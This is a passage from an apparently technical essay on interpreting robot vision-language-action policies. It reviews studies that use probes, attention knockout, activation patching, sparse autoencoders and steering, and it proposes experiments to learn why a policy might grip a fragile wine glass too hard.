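|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

SmolVLA lifted "full" containers more slowly, by 9.2 millimetres per step, but it was reacting to the wording rather than showing caution. It also slowed by 9.3 millimetres per step when the instruction said "empty" and by 6.9 when the name was merely longer. Its success rate fell from 71% to 12% with the "full" containers, mostly because of the rewording alone.

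π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA responded to the visible contents, but they lifted the heavier objects faster, by 7.3 and 2.7 millimetres per step. Xu attributes this to the changed pixels. Another possibility is that the heavy object made the arm lag behind its commands and the policy reacted to the lag. Xu guarded against this in the three policies that plan 50 steps at a time, but these two weren't among them. Showing the coffee without adding its weight would distinguish the two explanations.

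None of the six policies adjusted its lift to an object's weight as a person would. But they had trained in a simulator that gives every object the same density, so weight depended only on size. A full carton weighed no more than an empty one, and the policies had no reason to learn that "full" means heavy. A policy that ignores mass could still respond to fragility, which should show in its grip more than in its lift. Comparing how it handles the wine glass and the glass's weighted plastic copy would test for this.

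### What each pattern of results would suggest

Suppose a policy crushes a wine glass, and the experimenter already knows that it can vary its grip. The experimenter also has probes for material and fragility that work on new objects, including lookalikes such as the steel goblet. *Encoded but Not in Control* uses another kind of probe, which recovers the object named in the instruction. Together, the probes could point to different causes:

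| What the probes find when the glass breaks | Cause it favours |
|---|---|
| The camera stream represents the glass as plastic, though the image shows that it is glass | Visual misclassification |
| The policy represents a different object as the one the person asked for | Semantic misunderstanding: a misread request |
| The policy represents the material correctly, but no stream carries information about fragility | Semantic misunderstanding: missing knowledge |
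| The vision-language part represents the glass as fragile, but the action expert doesn't | Safety-reasoning failure |
| Both parts represent the glass as fragile, and the policy commands a hard grip | Safety-reasoning failure, or training that never paired fragile objects with a light grip |
| Both parts represent the glass as fragile, and the policy commands a light grip | Execution failure |

Conclusions from the third and fourth patterns are the least certain, because they depend on a probe finding nothing. The experimenter can strengthen them by checking that the same kind of probe, on the same layer, can decode another property that is about as hard to detect.

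Probes as accurate as Xu's couldn't diagnose a single breakage, since they misorder about three in ten pairs of objects. They would probably do better on a wine glass and a tin can than on two objects of similar fragility. An experimenter could compare many runs in which the glass broke with many in which it didn't. If the policy represented the glass as less fragile before the breakages, that would suggest a link between the representation and the grip, although something else, such as poor lighting, could have affected both.

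## Whether what the policy represents controls what it does

To find out whether a policy's representation of fragility affects its grip, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the grip changes. An activation intervention does this by altering some of the policy's activations while it runs, without changing the camera images or the instruction.

If a probe can read from the activations that a wine glass is fragile, that establishes only that the information is present. If removing the information makes the policy grip harder, it was necessary for the lighter grip. If inserting it into a run with a hard grip makes the grip lighter, it was sufficient, given everything else in that run. Information can also be present without affecting what the robot does, and the name of an object in an instruction is a clear example.

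### An object that the policy encodes but does not pick up

*Encoded but Not in Control* tested four policies on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated scenes in which the robot has to put a named grocery item in a basket. Two are VLAs (π0.5 and GR00T N1.7) and two are world action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA). The researchers kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different item in the scene, for example "milk" instead of "ketchup". They also tested the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes.

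| Policy | Goes for the newly named item | Completes the task with it | Goes for the old item | Completes the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
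| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

All the items in the simulated scenes were within reach and had appeared in the training data, so unfamiliar objects can't easily explain the result.

The policies do react to words. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a hat beside a volcano, π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal which task the robot should do, success fell from 98.0% to 11.7%.

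The researchers then used a layerwise action lens to look for the effect of the words inside the network. Normally, only the activations of the last layer go through the final step that turns them into movements. The lens applies that step to earlier layers as well, which gives a rough idea of the movement the policy is forming at each one. For each changed instruction, the researchers computed

D = (1/d) ‖â_changed − â_original‖²,

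where â is the movement read from a given layer and d is the number of values in it. They used the same images, robot state and starting noise for both instructions, so only the words could cause a difference. Naming another item in the scene changed the predicted movement more than naming an absent object did.

The new name therefore affects how the policy computes the movement. However, D measures only the size of the change, so it can't show whether the movement shifted towards the milk. The researchers also analysed only one successful run per policy.

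Linear probes recovered the newly named item almost perfectly from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes read the activations of the instruction's own words, which include the item's name, so this result shows that the network had not erased the name, but not that the policy had connected "milk" with the carton in the image.

Attention weights, which set how much information each token takes from each of the others, offer some evidence about the connection between what the policy represents and what it does. In one example, the researchers changed the instruction to π0.5 from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. Attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. If this is typical, the policy encodes the new name but attaches it to the old object.

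They also estimated how much the tokens that generate the movement draw from each source. Let eᵢⱼ be everything that action token i collects from source token j, added up across the network. The share from source j is

sᵢⱼ = ‖eᵢⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖eᵢₖ‖,

where the sum in the divisor covers all the sources. For π0.5, the instruction supplied 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 18.5% to 23.4%, 13.5% and about 12%.

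A quarter seems a substantial contribution for one short sentence alongside several camera images, although the researchers call it weak. The measure also covers only what the action tokens take directly from the words. If the image tokens already contain information from the instruction, the measure counts that information as coming from the images.

Fine-tuning the policies on robot tasks made their activations for the instruction depend more on the scene. The researchers split these activations into 12 components and calculated how much of the variation in each depended only on the scene and how much only on the named item. In every layer they analysed from the second onwards, the scene's share rose and the item's share fell in all 12 components. This fits the robot's behaviour, but the researchers don't claim to have found its cause, since they changed the instructions and measured the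 activations without intervening on them.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests whether a route through the network is necessary. The experimenter blocks attention along one route, such as the one from the image tokens to the action tokens. If the robot then fails at tasks it could do before, the policy relied on that route in some way.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, did this with π0.5 and OpenVLA in simulation. They blocked attention between images and words while the policy processed its inputs, and attention from the action tokens to either source while it generated the movement. Each success rate comes from 200 runs:

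| Policy | Blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Between images and words | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | Words to actions | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Images to actions | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Between images and words, and words to actions | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
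| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Between images and words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Words to actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Images to actions | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

π0.5 can mostly do without the direct route from words to actions that OpenVLA needs, but it still needs the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, blocking attention between images and words cut π0.5's success to 11.5%, close to chance. The instruction therefore seems to affect movement through the image tokens, which absorb information from the words before the action expert uses them. So a small direct share of attention doesn't imply a small influence, and an experimenter who looks for a representation of fragility only in the words "wine glass" could miss it in the image tokens, where the action expert would access it.

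The results for LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, show that a knockout can be misleading. Blocking attention between images and words reduced π0.5's success to zero, but also blocking the route from words to actions brought it back to 71.5%. If the exchange between images and words had been necessary, the second block could not have helped. Perhaps words cut off from the images produce activations unlike any from training, and the action expert does better without them.

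Another comparison suggests that some of the drop in performance has little to do with the instruction's meaning. Blocking π0.5's action tokens from only the instruction lowered performance by 1.3 percentage points on average. Blocking them from all the text, including a start marker and a line break, lowered it by about 14 points.

Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures produced by a knockout with those that arise naturally in unfamiliar situations. When they call a route necessary, they mean only under the particular intervention they used.

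For the wine glass, blocking all attention to the image would probably make the arm miss the glass, which would reveal nothing about fragility. The experimenter could instead remove only the component of the activations that the fragility probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a set of activations, the altered activations are

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

The experimenter would do this in a run where the policy grips the glass lightly. If the grip tightens, the policy was using something along that direction. A run in which the policy crushes the glass can't provide this evidence, because the grip is already too tight.

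### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If copying them from a successful run into a failing one makes it succeed, they contain enough information to change the outcome. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the successful run depended on its original activations.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used this method on five VLAs and on ACT, which has no language input. In one experiment, they recorded the activations in π0.5's vision-language part while it followed the correct instruction, then inserted them while the policy received an empty one:

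| LIBERO tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Empty instruction, recorded activations inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% |
| Object | 92% | 22% | 70% |
| Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% |

The activations restored most of the success that the instruction had provided on Goal and Object. The gain on Spatial could be due to chance.

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded activations during task A and inserted them while the robot faced the scene and instruction for task B. At each step t, they replaced the activations H of the chosen layers:

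H(B, t) ← H(A, t).

They then checked whether the robot's commands were closer to those from task A or task B. The override rate is the share that were closer to A, excluding near-ties, the steps where the commands were almost equally close to both. It was 99.6% for π0.5 over 1,968 episodes, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of them. The override rates were 99.8% for X-VLA, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Near-ties made up 60% of the steps for X-VLA, and including them lowered the range for the top three policies to between 52.8% and 99.6%.

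Grant and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, using one task with a soft toy and a bowl and another with blocks. When they inserted activations from the blocks task, the arm followed that task in 26 of 26 runs, despite the instruction to move the toy. When they inserted activations from the toy task during the blocks task, it followed the toy task in 18 of 26. The arm never switched tasks without an insertion and switched in only 1 of 48 runs with random changes of the same size, so the effect depended on what the activations contained, not just on the disturbance.

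They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording and inserted the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs.

This conclusion seems too strong, because they inserted the activations into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Almost no processing is left after that point to account for the new scene, so the insertion is close to replaying the recorded movement. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position. The policy can evidently use an object's current position, but by the last layers it has already turned that position into a movement.

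An edit earlier in the policy's computation can change the goal while the policy still computes the movement. On four of the five VLAs, Grant and colleagues could make the policy select the right task without an instruction by editing the vision-language part where the instruction would have been. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not have this effect. To test whether fragility affects the grip, an experimenter should therefore intervene before the last layers, where an edit may copy only a light grip.

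### Sparse autoencoders

Patching a whole layer copies everything in it, including where the arm is going and how hard the gripper will close. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate this mixture into features that an experimenter can change one at a time. It is a small network trained on the policy's activations, and it works as follows:

1. An encoder converts the activations h into a list of features z and keeps only the most active ones, often about 64 per token.
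2. A decoder adds up the directions that belong to those features to produce a reconstruction, ĥ.
3. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖², so the few active features have to capture as much of h as possible.
4. The experimenter looks for a pattern in when a feature is active, for example whenever the gripper closes on glassware.

This shows only that the information is present. To test whether it affects the robot's behavior, the experimenter has to change the feature and run the robot. Switching the feature off tests whether it is necessary for the behavior, and increasing it tests whether it is sufficient.

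Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, multiply a chosen feature by α to get an edited list z′, then update the activations with

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z),

where Dec is the decoder. This preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Replacing h with the reconstruction can do great harm even before any edit. It cut OpenVLA's success from 68.0% to 34.8% at the last layer and to almost zero at three earlier ones, although the autoencoders captured at least 91% of the variance. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of runs at every layer they tested. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and such errors build up over a run.

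They choose which features to test by finding moments when the path of the robot's hand changes, grouping those that recur across runs of a task, and looking for features whose activity spikes, rises or falls at those moments. Editing individual features chosen this way measurably lowered OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, editing single features in the vision-language part had little effect, while editing the action expert made performance collapse, whether they chose features by their timing or by their average activity. Such a collapse shows that the policy is sensitive to the edit, but not what the feature represents. In experiments on a real robot, some edits changed its motion in ways that success rates don't capture.

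Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an object slipping, because it looks for events only in the path of the hand. It would also miss the jaws tightening on a wine glass while the hand stayed still, which makes it particularly weak for fragile objects. The researchers suggest adding contact and force signals.

A feature may also seem unimportant because others duplicate it. In simulation, Grant and colleagues switched off single features linked to concepts such as particular objects and movements. This had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs they tried, depending on the policy. If switching off a "fragile" feature left the grip unchanged, other features might still be carrying the same information.

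The policy's success also depends on how the autoencoder combines tokens. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of runs when Grant and colleagues inserted reconstructions made from each action token separately, but in 3% when they averaged the tokens first. Averaging perhaps mixed the approach to an object with the grasp.

Some evidence suggests that features can direct a real robot. Swann and colleagues (2026) worked with π0.5 in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Grant and colleagues report that they could influence which object it chose by changing features while the instruction was empty. This is evidence that changing features is enough to influence the choice of object, but not that it is enough to influence how firmly the robot holds it.

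### Steering

Steering pushes activations towards a concept without copying them from another run. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer individual neurons. One part of each layer produces its output as a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)wᵢ,

where wᵢ is a fixed direction for neuron i and fᵢ(x) is how active the neuron is for input x. The researchers list the words that each wᵢ makes most likely. They then select a group of neurons associated with a word such as "slow" and fix their activity at a chosen value, α, while the policy runs.

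In simulation, OpenVLA made 27.73% larger movements on average with "fast" neurons activated than with "slow" ones. Depending on how many neurons were activated and how strongly, the effect ranged from −0.09 standard deviations, a negligible difference in the wrong direction, to 1.42, a large one.

Häon and colleagues also steered π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm. They first fine-tuned it on recordings of the robot carrying a toy penguin at different heights, with instructions that didn't mention height. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and had more effect than adding "low" to the instruction. Activating "high" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the policy already lifted the toy high. In a similar test of speed, activating "slow" neurons made the policy predict the slowest movements, but the arm carried out the unsteered commands.

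These results suggest that steering can sometimes work when instructions have little effect. But the policy had seen both high and low paths in training. Steering may be unable to produce a light grip in a policy that has seen only one way to close its gripper.

Steering tests whether changing a policy's activations is enough to change its behavior, but a strong push can produce activations that never occur in normal use. It can therefore show that the policy is able to respond to a concept without showing that it normally does. The meaning of the concept can also be unclear. Häon and colleagues mention "careful" as a concept one could steer, but they report tests only of speed, height and direction. They also warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". A test of "careful" would therefore need to measure grip force in runs where the robot lifts the glass.

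Grant and colleagues' overview of research on VLAs compares seven intervention studies, including their own. The changes they describe involve speed, height, grasping, the choice of object or task, and success. They describe none of the seven as changing a representation of fragility.

### Copying a careful grasp into a careless one

Suppose a policy sometimes commands a grip of 4 newtons for a wine glass and sometimes 12, even though the instruction is the same and the glass is in the same place. An experimenter could use patching to find where the difference arises:

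1. Record the images, the robot's state, the activations and the random starting noise in a careful run and a careless one.
2. Return to the inputs from the careless run just before the jaws close.
3. Replace the activations at one point in the network with those from the same moment in the careful run, and let the rest of the policy continue.
4. Record the new grip command and repeat the test at other points, working from the images towards the movement.

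If F is the commanded force, the recovery at each point is

recovery = (F_careless − F_patched) / (F_careless − F_careful).

A patched command of 6 newtons, for example, gives a recovery of (12 − 6)/(12 − 4), or 75%. Here are two possible patterns, with invented numbers:

| Where the experimenter inserts the careful activations | Recovery, policy A | Recovery, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens leaving the vision encoder | 80% | 0% |
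| Last layers of the vision-language part | 90% | 5% |
| First layers of the action expert | 95% | 75% |
| Last layers of the action expert | 100% | 100% |

In policy A, most of the difference is already present in the vision encoder's output. Perhaps a reflection made the glass look like plastic in the careless run. In policy B, the vision-language part contributes almost nothing to the difference. The light and hard grips probably came from different starting noise in the action expert. This could happen if the demonstrations included both grips and the policy never learned to use fragility to choose between them.

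We can infer little about the cause from the last row, because by that point the activations largely determine the movement. Copying them is therefore much like imposing the light grip from outside the policy.

The experimenter also needs to know which information made the difference. The image tokens in policy A could contain a better estimate of the glass's position as well as its material. To test one property at a time, the experimenter can copy only the component along a probe's direction, w:

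h′ = h + [(h_careful − h) · w]w.

If copying the material representation loosens the grip, the policy had probably misclassified the glass. If that has no effect but copying fragility in the vision-language part loosens the grip, the policy may not have linked glass with breaking. If fragility loosens the grip only when the experimenter inserts it into the action expert, the information was probably not reaching the part that selects the grip. These conclusions depend on how well the probe separates fragility from related properties. For example, a direction that also encodes size could loosen the grip by making the policy treat the glass as wider.

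As controls, copying activations from another careless run or making a random change of the same size should leave the grip hard. Copying the "fragile" component into a run with a steel goblet would test whether it also lightens the grip on other objects. Copying activations from the careless run into the careful one would test whether the light grip depended on the same information.

The experimenter could do most of this without risking any glasses, by calculating the grip command from recorded inputs instead of moving the robot. *Encoded but Not in Control* compared instructions this way for its action lens. Confirming that the new command gives a safe grasp is the only step that would require the robot to pick up a real glass.

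The experiment needs at least one run in which the policy holds a fragile object lightly. If the policy grips every wine glass too hard, the experimenter could copy from a run with another fragile object. If it holds nothing lightly, there is no run to copy from, and the problem more likely lies in its training labels or gripper.

### Fragility that is encoded but unused

If probes show that a policy represents a wine glass as fragile but the policy still grips it hard, there is a grounding gap, meaning that the information is present but doesn't control the action. The term also covers failures unrelated to care, such as when a policy encodes "milk" but picks up the ketchup. A safety-reasoning failure is narrower. It occurs when a policy has the facts about an object but fails to get from them to careful handling.

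How to classify the wine glass failure depends on what it means for a policy to have a fact. One could argue that a policy has a fact if a probe can decode it from the policy's internal activations. On this view, a policy that already encodes what a wine glass looks like and that glass is fragile wouldn't benefit from more pictures of glassware or more facts about glass, so it must be failing to infer from the glass's fragility that it should handle the glass carefully.

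But the activations may contain information that no later part of the policy can use. Xu's probes found traces of fragility in VLAs, some of which may be left over from the original VLM's training. Owning a book about glass doesn't teach a person that glass breaks if they haven't read it. It seems better to say that a policy has the fact only if the information affects something it does, such as how it answers a question or how slowly it approaches the glass.

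An experimenter can test this by strengthening the fragility signal and observing the grip:

- If the grip loosens, the policy can use the signal, but it was too weak or something else outweighed it. This is a safety-reasoning failure as well as a grounding gap.
- If the grip doesn't change, but the policy approaches fragile objects more slowly and grips lightly when told to, it has the fact and is able to act carefully. The link between fragility and grip is missing, which is also a safety-reasoning failure.
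- If fragility affects nothing the policy does, the probe has found a grounding gap at most. Calling this a failure of reasoning would credit the policy with knowledge that it may never have been able to use.

The tomato sauce example suggests another possibility, that the policy encodes fragility for the words "wine glass" but attaches those words to a plastic tumbler beside the glass. It could then hold the tumbler very gently and knock the wine glass over. This would still be a grounding gap, but the mistake would be about which object the person meant, so a stronger fragility signal would only make the robot more careful with the tumbler.
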